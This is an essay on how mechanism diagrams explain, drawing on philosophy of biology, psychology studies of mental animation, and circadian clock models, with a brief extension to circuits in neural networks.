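# Diagrams in mechanistic explanation, from biology to neural networks

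## What mechanisms, schemas and mechanism diagrams are

A mechanism diagram is a drawing of how something works. Its marks stand for the parts of a system and what those parts do, and its layout stands for relations among them. Biologists routinely draw such diagrams, from hearts with arrows for blood flow to chains of molecule names linked by arrows. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now draw similar diagrams of the computations inside trained models. Some of these diagrams explain the behaviour in question, while others only record a guess or rename the behaviour. To work out when a diagram explains how something works, philosophers of biology have started by asking what a mechanism is.

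### Parts and activities

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the working parts, and activities are what the parts do to bring about change. The phenomenon is the regular pattern of behaviour that the mechanism produces and that prompts people to look for a mechanism.

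For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing neurotransmitter molecules. These diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and depolarize it, meaning that they shift the voltage across its membrane in the positive direction. The parts of this mechanism are the cells, molecules and receptors, and its activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarizing. The mechanism also depends on organization, because the cells have to be close enough together for diffusion to work, and the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right rate.

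In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations they carry out, and the way both are organized. Their example is the heart, whose four chambers contract and relax while four valves stop blood from flowing backwards. An operation typically has an active part, which starts it or keeps it going, and a passive part, which changes. When the heart pumps, the chambers are active and the blood is passive.

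Accounts of mechanisms differ over the status of activities, and this is the difference that matters for diagrams. Machamer and colleagues call themselves dualists because they hold that activities and parts are both basic categories and that neither can be reduced to the other. They reject describing a mechanism wholly in terms of things, their properties and changes in those properties, arguing that we learn what a thing can do only by learning what it does. For example, no one knows that aspirin can relieve a headache without knowing that aspirin produces relief. They also reject accounts that keep only processes, because they know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that is not the activity of some entity. Bechtel and Abrahamsen chose the word "operation" for a more practical reason, which was to draw attention to the parts involved. An enzyme operates on something, and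 the account should include that thing as well as the enzyme. A third view, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen attribute to the philosopher Stuart Glennan, describes interactions, in which a change in one part's properties causes a change in a property of another part.

None of these philosophers frames the difference in terms of arrows, but it affects what an arrow in a diagram has to show. If Glennan is right, an arrow from A to B may need to show only that B changes when A does. If the dualists are right, that arrow leaves out part of the mechanism, because it doesn't specify whether A binds B, cuts it or pulls it open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that philosophers have since broadly adopted a "minimal" definition, which mentions activities and interactions together and requires only that their organization be responsible for the phenomenon.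 It no longer requires a mechanism to work regularly or serve a function. Both camps can accept this wording, but it leaves open how much an arrow has to show.

### From set-up to termination

Machamer and colleagues work through one case in detail, the protein channel that lets sodium ions into a nerve cell. They drew their own diagram of it from a textbook's verbal description, with three panels that read from top to bottom.

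The top panel shows the set-up conditions. The inside of a resting cell is at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The channel lies in the membrane. One part of it is a corkscrew with evenly spaced positive charges, and another is a hairpin turn with its own pattern of charge. In the middle panel, a voltage change spreading along the cell repels the corkscrew's positive charges, the corkscrew rotates, and a pore opens. The protein bends and the hairpins move into the pore. Their charges make the pore selective for sodium, so sodium ions move through it into the cell. The bottom panel shows the termination conditions, which are more sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage that peaks at around +50 millivolts.

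They avoid calling the two ends "input" and "output", for reasons that affect how to read any diagram of this kind. Most of the set-up does not go into the mechanism. The channel's shape and position, the temperature and the acidity are conditions already in place, and a reader who ignores them cannot see why the next step follows. People choose the end point because it is what they wanted to understand, or because it completes what looks like a single process, and nothing need "come out" of the mechanism there. The division into stages is also partly a convenience, since the corkscrew turns continuously as the voltage rises.

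Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that describing mechanisms by their starts and finishes keeps attention on linear processes, when a mechanism inside a larger one continually responds to conditions around it. In an example they diagram from cell metabolism, a compound called acetyl-CoA feeds a later stage of energy production. When more of it builds up than that stage can use, it inhibits an enzyme earlier in the chain that produces it. Whoever describes such a loop chooses where it begins. Machamer and colleagues do allow for forks, joins and cycles, so the disagreement is one of emphasis, but it matters for a biological clock, which has no natural last step.

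Continuity holds the stages of a mechanism together. Suppose a mechanism runs A→B→C. Machamer and colleagues place the explanation in the activities that the arrows stand for. If nobody can name the activity that leads from B to C, the account has a gap there, however much anyone knows about B and C themselves. Someone can easily draw an arrow across that gap, and the diagram will look the same as one whose author knew what happened at every step.

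### Levels, and where a field stops

Most parts of a mechanism are mechanisms too. The opening of the sodium channel is a component of depolarization, which is a component of signalling between nerve cells, which is a component of most of what the central nervous system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one item is at a lower "level" than another if it is a part of the other and its activity contributes to what the whole is doing. Size does not determine level, since things of very different sizes can work side by side in one mechanism. No single set of levels applies across nature, because different phenomena usually require different divisions into parts.

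Philosophers have a standard drawing of a mechanism. *Long descriptions for some figures in Mechanisms in Science* (Craver, Tabery and Illari, 2024) describes it as one ellipse above another, with dotted lines between them. The upper ellipse contains the phenomenon, a system doing something. The lower one contains four parts, each with its own activity, and arrows connect the parts, running in both directions between the middle two. An arrow means that one part acts on another, whereas the dotted lines mean that the phenomenon consists of the parts and activities in the lower ellipse. A reader who mistook the dotted lines for arrows would think that the parts act first and then, as a separate event, cause the whole to act.

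The nesting has to end somewhere. Machamer and colleagues call the end "bottoming out": a field's descriptions stop at components that its members accept as fundamental, or at least as unproblematic for their purposes. Molecular biologists stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions. The activities at which they stop fall, on this account, into four kinds:

- geometrico-mechanical, such as fitting, turning and opening
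- electro-chemical, such as attracting, repelling and bonding
- energetic, such as diffusion from a higher concentration to a lower one
- electro-magnetic, such as the conduction of impulses along a nerve

In 1999 these biologists rarely looked for the quantum physics behind a chemical bond, and a neurobiologist studying animal behaviour might well have stopped explaining at a level far above molecules. The level at which a field stops can shift as the field changes. So a diagram can be complete for one group of researchers but leave out everything that interests another. Where a field stops also affects which explanations its members find intelligible, though an intelligible explanation can be false, as the history of protein synthesis shows.

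### Schemas and sketches

Scientists usually want to describe a type of mechanism rather than every detail of one instance. Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of such a type a mechanism schema, provided that people can fill it in with known parts and activities. Their example is a diagram from a 1965 textbook by James Watson. In simplified form, the diagram is DNA→RNA→protein. The first arrow, labeled "transcription", represents the copying of DNA's sequence of chemical units, called bases, into RNA. The second, labeled "translation", represents the building of a protein from amino acids in the order that the RNA sequence fixes. A further arrow represents the duplication of DNA.

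Each of those one-word labels stands for a great deal of chemistry, which biologists can spell out when they need to, and this makes the diagram a schema. If they fill the first position with a particular DNA sequence, they can predict the order of amino acids in the last. An experimenter can also use the schema as a blueprint, choosing actual molecules for each position, letting the process run, then altering one part and observing what happens to the product.

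Machamer and colleagues, like many textbooks, call Watson's diagram a diagram of the "central dogma". They don't mention that Crick, who coined the phrase, meant something else by it, as Cobb (2017) points out in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*. Crick claimed that once information, meaning the order of the units in a sequence, has got into a protein, "it can't get out again". In notes of 1956 he drew his own diagram. He thought that four transfers plainly occurred: DNA to DNA, DNA to RNA, RNA to protein, and RNA to RNA in some viruses. He used dotted lines for two that seemed possible but for which he had no evidence, DNA directly to protein and RNA back to DNA. He considered three others impossible, all of them starting from protein.

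The two diagrams share vocabulary and look similar, but an arrow in Watson's stands for an activity in the making of a protein, while an arrow in Crick's stands for a possible transfer of sequence, by whatever means. *Nature* confused the two in 1970, when it ran an editorial titled "Central dogma reversed" after Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Crick had to reply that he had never called that transfer impossible. The discovery contradicts the one-way chain in Watson's textbook but not Crick's claim. Cobb adds that students who learn the chain often fail to grasp what its arrows mean, which is roughly what one would expect if the explanation lies in the arrows and the textbook concentrates on the molecules they connect.

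The viruses are useful for another purpose, which is to separate two properties that are easy to run together. Abstraction is a matter of how little detail a description contains. Scope is a matter of how many cases it fits. Watson's schema is highly abstract and also wide in scope, since it holds for most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses, though, the schema is just

RNA→protein

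and in retroviruses, whose genetic material is RNA that the infected cell first copies into DNA, it is

RNA→DNA→RNA→protein.

Machamer and colleagues observe that both are exactly as abstract as Watson's, because both name kinds of molecule and leave out the chemistry. Their scope, however, is far smaller. The viral schema is shorter only because the process has fewer steps, not because it leaves out more detail. A description can also be very abstract and have a scope of one, if it describes a single heart in a single animal with hardly any detail. Crick later classified his transfers by something close to scope. According to *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, a paper on a bacterial defence against viruses, his 1970 restatement distinguished general transfers, which occur routinely in cells, from special ones, which occur only in restricted contexts.

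A mechanism schema leaves out known details, whereas a mechanism sketch has gaps because nobody knows the details yet. Sketches mark these gaps with black boxes and question marks, and also with words such as "activate" and "inhibit", which can seem to describe an activity when researchers have yet to find out what it is.

Machamer and colleagues illustrate this with two drawings of protein synthesis from the early 1950s. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew the supply of energy, the activation of amino acids and the site in the cell where they join into a protein. His diagram has no step that puts the amino acids in order, although their order is what makes one protein different from another. Watson's 1954 drawing included such a step. He supposed that RNA had holes of different shapes along it, that each kind of amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it, and that neighbours then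 bonded. The proposal was reasonable, because it used parts that biologists believed in and an activity, geometrical fitting, that they accepted without further explanation, but it was false. By 1958 two Soviet researchers, Belozersky and Spirin, had found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA was, hardly varied between species whose DNA varied a great deal, so it could not have held enough differently shaped holes. The explanation that worked needed new parts, messenger RNA and transfer RNA, and a different activity, the weak hydrogen bonding of matching bases.

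Filling a gap in a diagram, then, does not guarantee that the account is correct, and scientists sometimes leave a gap where they already know something. Zamecnik wrote to the three philosophers in December 1999 that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, but nobody could have learned this from the drawing, which shows no role for DNA. The boundary between sketch and schema is also blurred. Machamer and colleagues call both drawings sketches in their caption but call Watson's a schema in their text, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two terms draw too sharp a line through what is always a matter of degree. The distinction is still useful if one applies it to each arrow separately and asks whether anyone could say what that arrow stands for.

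### Why philosophers ignored diagrams

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had little reason to look at drawings, because their leading account of explanation held that explanations consist of sentences connected by logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)* describes this account, the deductive-nomological model, which Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. In this model, to explain a fact is to deduce a statement of it from premises that include at least one general law and usually statements of particular circumstances. For instance, one explains Galileo's law of falling bodies by deducing it from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth.

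The model has well-known problems. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. In biology, the model's focus on laws also seems misplaced. Bechtel and Abrahamsen consider the generalization that cells make no more than three molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, for a given amount of oxygen. They argue that even if this is called a law, it only describes the phenomenon. The explanation is that the step that makes ATP occurs three times in the series of reactions that uses up the oxygen. They also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "protein synthesis" and "mechanism", but none that contained both "protein synthesis" and "law". This suggests that biologists think they are looking for mechanisms, though counting titles proves little about what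 explanation is.

If explanations are deductions, a diagram can only help people who find the deduction hard to follow. Perini (2005), in *Explanation in two dimensions*, argues that philosophers writing about explanation did not consider what pictures contribute because of the deductive model's legacy and a wider habit of studying only language. She includes the new writers on mechanisms in this criticism. Machamer and colleagues reproduce several diagrams and remark that the arrows in them stand for activities, but they do not analyse how a diagram conveys its content. Bechtel and Abrahamsen go further and treat diagrams as tools for reasoning as well as communication. They also insist that explaining is something people do with representations, while others hold that the explanation is the mechanism itself. This dispute bears on what could make a diagram correct.

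### Biological clocks and neural networks

Circadian rhythms are cycles of about 24 hours in processes such as sleep, body temperature and gene activity. They continue even without a daily signal of light and dark. Research on the clocks inside cells has centred on a feedback loop in which certain genes produce proteins that, hours later, shut those genes down, until the proteins break down and the cycle starts again.

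Machamer and colleagues made their claims only for molecular biology and neurobiology and left open how much further the analysis applies, so extending it to artificial neural networks is an inference from their work. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed rule and passes the answer on. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, so, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Most language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, use a design called the transformer. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position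 in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary units. Some heads specialize. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites a study of an early model, BERT, in which particular heads linked verbs to their direct objects. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as representing something, such as "Texas". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as a direction in the space of possible activity, which may involve one unit or many. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce a particular behaviour. One of the simplest known circuits consists of two attention heads in sequence. It lets a model that has seen the word A followed by the word B predict B when A appears again.

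## How a diagram represents a mechanism and how a reader runs it

We can judge whether an arrow leaves out part of a mechanism only if we know how a diagram gets its meaning. Perini, who criticized philosophers for reproducing scientific diagrams without analysing them, offers an analysis that starts by comparing diagrams with writing.

### Characters and their arrangement

A printed sentence is a series of characters, and its meaning depends on which characters it contains and in what order. The distance between two words on the page normally means nothing. Like a sentence, a diagram consists of characters that a reader can identify one by one, such as a box, an arrow or the name of a molecule, but its meaning depends on how they are arranged in two dimensions. Moving a molecule's name from outside a shape to inside it may change the diagram's meaning.

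The idea of identifiable characters, which Perini takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, distinguishes diagrams from other scientific pictures. An electron micrograph, an image made with a beam of electrons, also uses spatial relations to represent spatial relations. But readers cannot divide it into a definite set of characters, each with its own meaning, as they can a diagram.

People can therefore translate any diagram into sentences. They need a word for whatever each character refers to and for each relation that the layout represents. If the language lacks some of these words, people can add them, because a diagram has only a finite number of characters. The translation may be long and dull, but it has the same content, so nobody can defend diagrams by claiming that they express what words cannot.

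The translator also has to know which spatial relations in a diagram represent spatial relations in the mechanism. Bechtel's *Diagrammatic Reasoning* discusses a published diagram of the circadian clock in mammalian cells. The boundary drawn around the nucleus represents a real boundary, so a line crossing it represents transport into or out of the nucleus. Apart from that, the positions of the shapes don't show where anything is in the cell.

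### One full cycle of the enzyme that makes ATP

Perini's main example is a diagram of F1 ATPase, the enzyme complex that makes ATP by joining ADP to phosphate. Making ATP requires energy, and biochemists wanted to know which step uses it. Paul Boyer's group at UCLA answered with the "binding-change" model.

In this model the enzyme has three chemically identical subunits, and at any moment each is in a different shape. A subunit in the "loose" shape tends to pick up ADP and phosphate. In the "tight" shape it holds them so firmly that they cannot leave, and they combine into ATP without any input of energy. In the "open" shape it holds ATP so weakly that the ATP escapes. Each subunit goes from loose to tight to open and back to loose. All three change shape together, and only when energy is available.

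The diagram expresses this with very few characters:

- Three arc-like shapes stand for a subunit that is loose, tight or open.
- Three arcs touching one another stand for one enzyme with its subunits in that combination of shapes.
- The name of a chemical in the hollow of an arc means that the chemical is bound to that subunit.
- A horizontal arrow stands for the change of the whole enzyme from one combination to the next.
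- A chemical's name at the end of a curved arrow means that the chemical joins or leaves at that point.

The subunit at the top is the same one in every drawing, and only its shape changes. A reader could easily miss this and think the enzyme is spinning, because the shapes seem to move around from one drawing to the next. Numbering the subunits makes it easier to follow the enzyme through a full cycle.

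| | Subunit 1 | Subunit 2 | Subunit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | loose, holding ADP and phosphate | tight, holding ATP | open, empty |
| After the first input of energy | tight, ATP forms | open, ATP leaves | loose, picks up ADP and phosphate |
| After the second | open, ATP leaves | loose, picks up ADP and phosphate | tight, ATP forms |
| After the third | loose, picks up ADP and phosphate | tight, ATP forms | open, ATP leaves |

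After three changes every subunit is back in its starting shape, and the enzyme has released three molecules of ATP. If the energy runs out, the subunits stop changing shape. The tight subunit keeps its ATP, and the loose one may hold ADP and phosphate, but they do not react there. So the energy changes the subunits' shapes, which releases the finished ATP and lets the next ADP and phosphate react. The reaction itself needs no energy. Nobody could learn this by studying one subunit alone, because it depends on how the three change together.

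The same characters can also express a rival hypothesis, so a biochemist can follow every convention of the diagram and still depict the enzyme incorrectly. Perini points out that a drawing with three loose arcs followed by three tight ones would be readable. It would show all the subunits going from loose to tight together, which contradicts the binding-change model.

### Why biologists draw what they could write

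Perini gives two reasons for biologists to draw the binding-change diagram even if sentences can express everything in it, as the last few paragraphs more or less did.

One is that people cannot take in some kinds of information in any other form. Her example is a second diagram of the same enzyme, showing its physical structure. In 1994 John Walker's group worked out the positions of the enzyme's atoms from the way its crystals scattered X-rays. A computer could print those positions as a list of coordinates. But a protein is a long folded chain, and two amino acids far apart along the chain may lie side by side in the folded molecule. Several positively charged ones close together, for example, will tend to bind a negatively charged phosphate. To find such a patch from the list, a person would have to calculate the relative positions of far too many amino acids. A trained reader can see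 the shape in the drawing. Perini argues that the diagram is "cognitively essential" for information like this.

This can't be why biologists draw the binding-change model, because people understand it well enough from a verbal description. Her other reason is that a diagram suits the kind of explanation the model gives. Biologists often explain what a system can do by what its components can do, which the philosopher Robert Cummins called functional analysis. In the enzyme, the relations between the components matter as much as the components themselves. Placing characters on a page also relates them to one another, so a diagram presents parts and relations together. A sentence has to name the parts and then state each relation separately, and its appearance is unrelated to how the enzyme is organized.

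Perini says that diagrams are more concise than sentences, and Jones (2014), comparing several accounts of what diagrams do in biology, summarizes her argument that way. But Perini gives more weight to the match between the form of the drawing and the structure of the model. It is less clear why that match should matter, because if a reader understands the sentences just as well, the drawing's resemblance to the enzyme seems merely elegant. She also accepts that diagrams have no advantage where visible features cannot show the important relations. For example, "HIV infection causes AIDS" works well as a sentence, and so does the claim that F1 is the complex that makes ATP. Her argument would be stronger with evidence that the match saves readers some work, and cognitive scientists have collected such evidence.

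### What layout saves the reader

In *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon observed that two representations can contain the same information but differ greatly in how easily people can draw conclusions from them. They illustrated this with a problem about pulleys.

In the problem, a rope runs over pulley A, with a light weight on one end and a heavy weight on the other. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which goes up over pulley B, fixed to the ceiling, then down under pulley C and back up to the ceiling, where it is tied. Pulley C is attached to the heavy weight and helps hold it up. How much heavier must the heavy weight be for everything to balance?

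If the light weight weighs one unit, the first rope pulls with a force of one unit on each side of pulley A, so it pulls the pulley down with a force of two. The second rope, which holds pulley A up, must therefore pull with a force of two along its whole length. This rope passes under pulley C and lifts the pulley on both sides, with a total force of four. The heavy weight hangs from pulley C and from the end of the first rope, so it must weigh four plus one, or five units.

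Larkin and Simon noted that people who read that description commonly want to sketch it. Each step of the solution applies a rule, for instance that a rope pulls equally hard on both sides of a pulley. To apply it, the solver needs to know which rope touches which pulley and what else is attached there. As Bechtel explains, the diagram puts those facts next to each other, so the solver only has to look in one place. In the written version they are scattered, and the solver has to search the text again at every step. Larkin and Simon based this on an analysis of the steps that a solver following their rules would need. They did not measure people's performance, but their analysis is a good reason to expect people to find the diagram easier.

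Jiajie Zhang did measure people, in experiments published in 1997. In his game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and whoever first holds three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise. Suppose someone writes the numbers in a square like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal in the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. A player who holds 2 and 5 can see that 8 would complete a line, but without the square has to do sums for each possible pair. Zhang's participants played against a computer that always went first and never lost, though they could always force a draw. According to Bechtel, they took much longer to find out how to draw in the number game than in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The two games have exactly the same winning combinations, so the information available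 cannot explain the difference. The square helps because players can find a line by looking instead of adding.

Nicholaos Jones and Olaf Wolkenhauer made a similar claim about cell biology in 2012. They called diagrams "locality aids" because, as Jones later summarized it, diagrams group together information that people need to use together. In a typical drawing of a cell, a line runs to a protein's symbol from each thing that acts on the protein. A reader who wants to know why the protein's level has changed can check those lines, whereas a written account might mention each influence in a different paragraph.

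This helps show why Perini's second reason matters in practice, since the relations built into a diagram are often the ones a reader needs for the next step. It also implies that grouping information to help with some questions makes others harder to answer, a limit that none of these authors discusses at length. If a diagram places molecules by their location in the cell, a reader who wants to know the order of events may have to jump back and forth across the page.

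Having the drawing on paper rather than in one's head also helps. Bechtel describes an experiment by Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg with the figure that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. They showed it to people so briefly that each person saw only one of the two animals. Even with hints, nobody could find the other animal in their mental image, but everyone found it after drawing the figure from memory and looking at the drawing. Other experiments, though, show that people can combine simple shapes into new figures in imagination quite well, and that drawing helps more if they have been trained to draw. Bechtel suggests that reasoning with diagrams may be a learned skill, one that schools seldom teach, and he mentions findings that students often ignore the diagrams in their textbooks.

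### Running a diagram in the head

The pulley problem was about forces in a system at rest. But a mechanism does something, and a printed diagram of it stays still, so the reader has to imagine the motion. Mary Hegarty, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls this mental animation.

In experiments first published in 1992, Hegarty showed people a drawing of a system of pulleys and asked how a particular pulley would turn when someone pulled the free end of the rope. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* reports that people took longest to answer for the pulley furthest from the pulled end and least time for the nearest. In a real system all the pulleys start turning at once, so people who imagined the whole system in motion should have taken about as long for each pulley. They also looked at the pulley in question and the parts that came before it, but not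 at the parts that came after. Hegarty concluded that people work out the motion piece by piece, starting with the pull on the rope and using what they infer about each part to infer what the next will do, until they reach the part they were asked about.

Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, tested this more thoroughly. They gave students a paper-folding test, which measures how well people can imagine a series of changes to a shape, and picked out high and low scorers. In their first experiment, 33 of these students saw a drawing of a pulley system with a sentence above it and had to decide as quickly as they could whether the sentence was true. Some sentences described motion, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise". Others described only how the parts were attached, such as "The lower pulley is attached to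 the weight". The parts they mentioned were at the beginning, middle or end of the chain of causes that starts with the pull on the rope. For one of the two pulley systems, the results for true sentences were:

| Position of the part in the chain | Average time, motion sentences | Average time, attachment sentences | Errors by low scorers, motion sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 7.1 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 2% |
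| Middle | 8.7 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 8% |
| End | 11.1 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 42% |

The attachment sentences make this convincing, because students took longer over parts near the end of the chain only when they had to work out motion. If those parts were simply harder to find in the drawing or to match with their names, the students should have been slower on both kinds of sentence. Times for motion sentences were nearly the same with the second pulley system, and in a further experiment that recorded the eye movements of 20 students.

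High scorers made errors less than 3% of the time overall, but they were not significantly faster than low scorers. By the end of the chain, low scorers did little better than chance. Hegarty and Sims infer that both groups broke the problem down in the same way and that low scorers made more mistakes in carrying it out.

In another of Hegarty's experiments, which Bechtel describes, people were slower and made more errors when they had to reason backward along the chain, inferring the motion of an earlier part from that of a later one. Even then, their eyes tended to move forward along the chain.

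The evidence suggests that people sometimes work out a step by picturing one part pushing the next, and sometimes by applying a rule they could put into words. Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people whether a knob on one gear would fit into a groove on another when the gears turned. People took longer the further the gears had to turn, as if they were turning them in imagination. With longer rows of gears, people at first imagined the gears one by one, often moving their hands. Once they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, they used that rule and gestured less. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) likewise describes mechanical reasoning as a mixture of simulation, beliefs about how things work, and rules of thumb derived from those beliefs.

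Imagining a process can give the right answer when a person's explicit beliefs give the wrong one. Hegarty describes a task in which a wide glass and a narrow glass contain water to the same height, and people have to say how far each must tilt before the water pours out. People who answered from what they believed did very badly, but those who closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass were almost always right.

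Working memory limits how much of a mechanism people can animate in their heads, because they have to remember what each part is doing while they work out the next. Hegarty, in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, wrote a computer simulation of a person animating a simple system with two pulleys. With unlimited memory, the program worked through the whole system in 12 steps. When she limited its memory to the equivalent of three items, it got stuck at step 8, before it reached the second pulley or the weight. It finished with four items, or with three if it discarded each part it no longer needed. So a person who fails near the end of the chain may have less memory available or may be using it badly, and Hegarty thinks both happen.

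People can also store intermediate results on the page, for example by drawing an arrow on each pulley as they work out which way it turns. In a study by Hegarty and Kathryn Steinhoff, only about half of the people allowed to make notes did so. Low scorers who made notes made fewer errors than those who did not, although people who choose to make notes may also differ in other ways.

Bechtel acknowledges that cognitive scientists had not studied biologists' mechanism diagrams specifically, so it is an inference that people read them the way they read pulley diagrams. Pulley problems are also unusually easy, because the drawing fixes which way every part moves and the reader only has to work out the direction. A line that means "inhibits" doesn't show how strongly or how soon the inhibitor acts. Hegarty also notes that people cannot break some mechanical systems down and animate them one piece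 at a time. Feedback loops, which are common in biology, cause a related difficulty, because the last part in the chain acts on the first and the reader has to trace the chain repeatedly.

### The same loop with and without a delay

Bechtel describes the clock mechanism in operation by following the diagram's loop once, as proteins shut down their own genes until the proteins become scarce. The same description can fit a system that barely oscillates, as a simple invented example shows, so it does not fully explain why the protein levels rise and fall.

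Imagine a protein that shuts down its own production. Every hour the cell loses 10% of whatever amount of the protein it has. In the same hour it makes 10 new units, but only if the level six hours earlier was below 50. If x(t) is the level at hour t, then

x(t + 1) = 0.9 × x(t) + 10 if x(t − 6) is below 50, and

x(t + 1) = 0.9 × x(t) otherwise.

Suppose the level starts at 0 and was 0 before that. It first passes 50 at hour 7. But production depends on the level six hours earlier, so production continues until hour 13, when the level is almost 75. Production then stops and the level falls. It drops below 50 at hour 17, but because of the same delay, production does not resume until hour 23, when the level is down to 26. From then on, the level swings between about 26 and 74, completing a full cycle every 20 hours.

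Without the delay, production depends on the current level. The level climbs as before and reaches 52 at hour 7. Production stops at once, the level falls to 47 an hour later, and production resumes. The cycle repeats, keeping the level around 50. This small wobble exists only because the rule applies once an hour, and it would shrink towards zero if the level were updated more often.

| Delay | Lowest level, once settled | Highest level, once settled | Length of a cycle |
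|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 47 | about 53 | 2 hours |
| 3 hours | about 35 | about 65 | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | about 26 | about 74 | 20 hours |

A biologist would draw all three systems the same way, with an arrow from the gene to the protein and a blunt-ended line from the protein back to the gene. The same description also fits all three: the protein accumulates, shuts down its own production, and declines, and then production resumes. On Perini's account, the same characters in the same arrangement translate into the same sentences. Even a skilled reader could not tell from the drawing which of the three systems it represents.

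Writing "6 hours" next to the blunt-ended line would give the reader all the information, but the reader would still face the problem that Hegarty studied. To find out how the system behaves, the reader has to keep track of the current level and the levels over the last six hours, and update them dozens of times. People can do this with pencil and paper, but very few could do it by looking at the diagram and imagining what happens. So mental animation can fail here either because the diagram omits something, which a better diagram would fix, or because the reader cannot carry out the calculation even with a complete diagram.

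### Equations for the fly clock

Real clocks are more complicated than this, and biologists rarely know the delays in advance. Bechtel says that researchers therefore often use computational models to find out what a proposed mechanism would do. Albert Goldbeter published an early and influential model of circadian rhythms in 1995, in *A model for circadian oscillations in the Drosophila period protein (PER)*. Drosophila is the fruit fly, and PER is a protein that reduces the activity of its own gene.

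Goldbeter's model keeps track of five quantities. M is the amount of messenger RNA copied from the gene. P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the amounts of PER outside the nucleus with no phosphate groups attached, with one and with two. N is the amount of PER inside the nucleus, where it can act on the gene. Each quantity has an equation for how fast it changes. The equation for messenger RNA has this form:

dM/dt = a × Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + Nⁿ) − b × M / (c + M)

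The first term is the rate at which the cell makes messenger RNA. When there is no PER in the nucleus, N is zero and production runs at its maximum rate, a. As N increases, production falls, reaching half the maximum when N equals K. The exponent n determines how sharply it falls. Goldbeter's standard value was 4, so doubling N from K to 2K cuts production from half the maximum to about 6% of it. The second term is the rate at which messenger RNA breaks down. Breakdown speeds up as M increases but can never exceed b, because the enzymes responsible have a maximum speed.

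The equation for PER in the nucleus is simpler:

dN/dt = k₁ × P₂ − k₂ × N

PER enters the nucleus at a rate proportional to the amount with two phosphates and leaves at a rate proportional to the amount inside. The other three equations work the same way. The cell makes P₀ in proportion to M. Enzymes convert P₀ to P₁ and P₁ to P₂, and other enzymes reverse each conversion. P₂ can also break down, at a rate that levels off as the breakdown of messenger RNA does.

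In these equations, the delay comes from the intermediate steps, since the cell has to make PER, attach two phosphates to it and move it into the nucleus before PER can affect the gene. None of the equations contains an explicit delay like the six hours in the toy example. Goldbeter concluded that attaching the phosphates in several steps makes it easier for this kind of feedback to produce oscillations.

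Because the equations have no simple exact solution, a computer must calculate the five quantities in small steps of time. With suitable parameter values, the model has a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that the quantities approach from different starting levels and return to after a small disturbance. Messenger RNA peaks several hours before PER does.

However, Goldbeter found that the rhythm is sustained only if the maximum rate at which PER breaks down lies between two critical values. Roughly, if PER breaks down too slowly, it keeps its gene suppressed, and if it breaks down too quickly, it never builds up enough to suppress the gene. Outside the range, the levels settle and stay constant. He found similar limits for the rate at which PER enters the nucleus. A diagram of the model has the same arrows whether the breakdown rate is within the range or not, so a reader can't tell from the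 arrows alone whether the clock would run.

Nobody had measured most of these rates in flies, and Goldbeter chose values that gave a cycle of about 24 hours. His results therefore show that a loop with these parts could keep time, but not that a fly's cells do it at these rates. They did rule out the possibility that such a loop would always settle into a steady state instead of producing a lasting rhythm.

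### What the diagram contributes to the model

Bechtel and Abrahamsen introduced the term "dynamic mechanistic explanation" in 2010 for explanations that combine the two approaches. Researchers first identify the parts of a mechanism, what each part does and how the parts are organized. They then use a computational model to find out how the mechanism behaves over time. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this second stage recomposition, because researchers put the parts and activities back together to see whether they produce the phenomenon. Mental animation is also recomposition, but it is less precise than a computational model.

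Such an explanation is still mechanistic because the equations describe the mechanism. In Goldbeter's model, M and N stand for amounts of molecules, and each term stands for something that happens to those molecules, such as breakdown or transport. A single wave-shaped curve could describe a 24-hour rhythm much more simply, and might even fit the measurements better, but nothing in it would correspond to a part of the fly.

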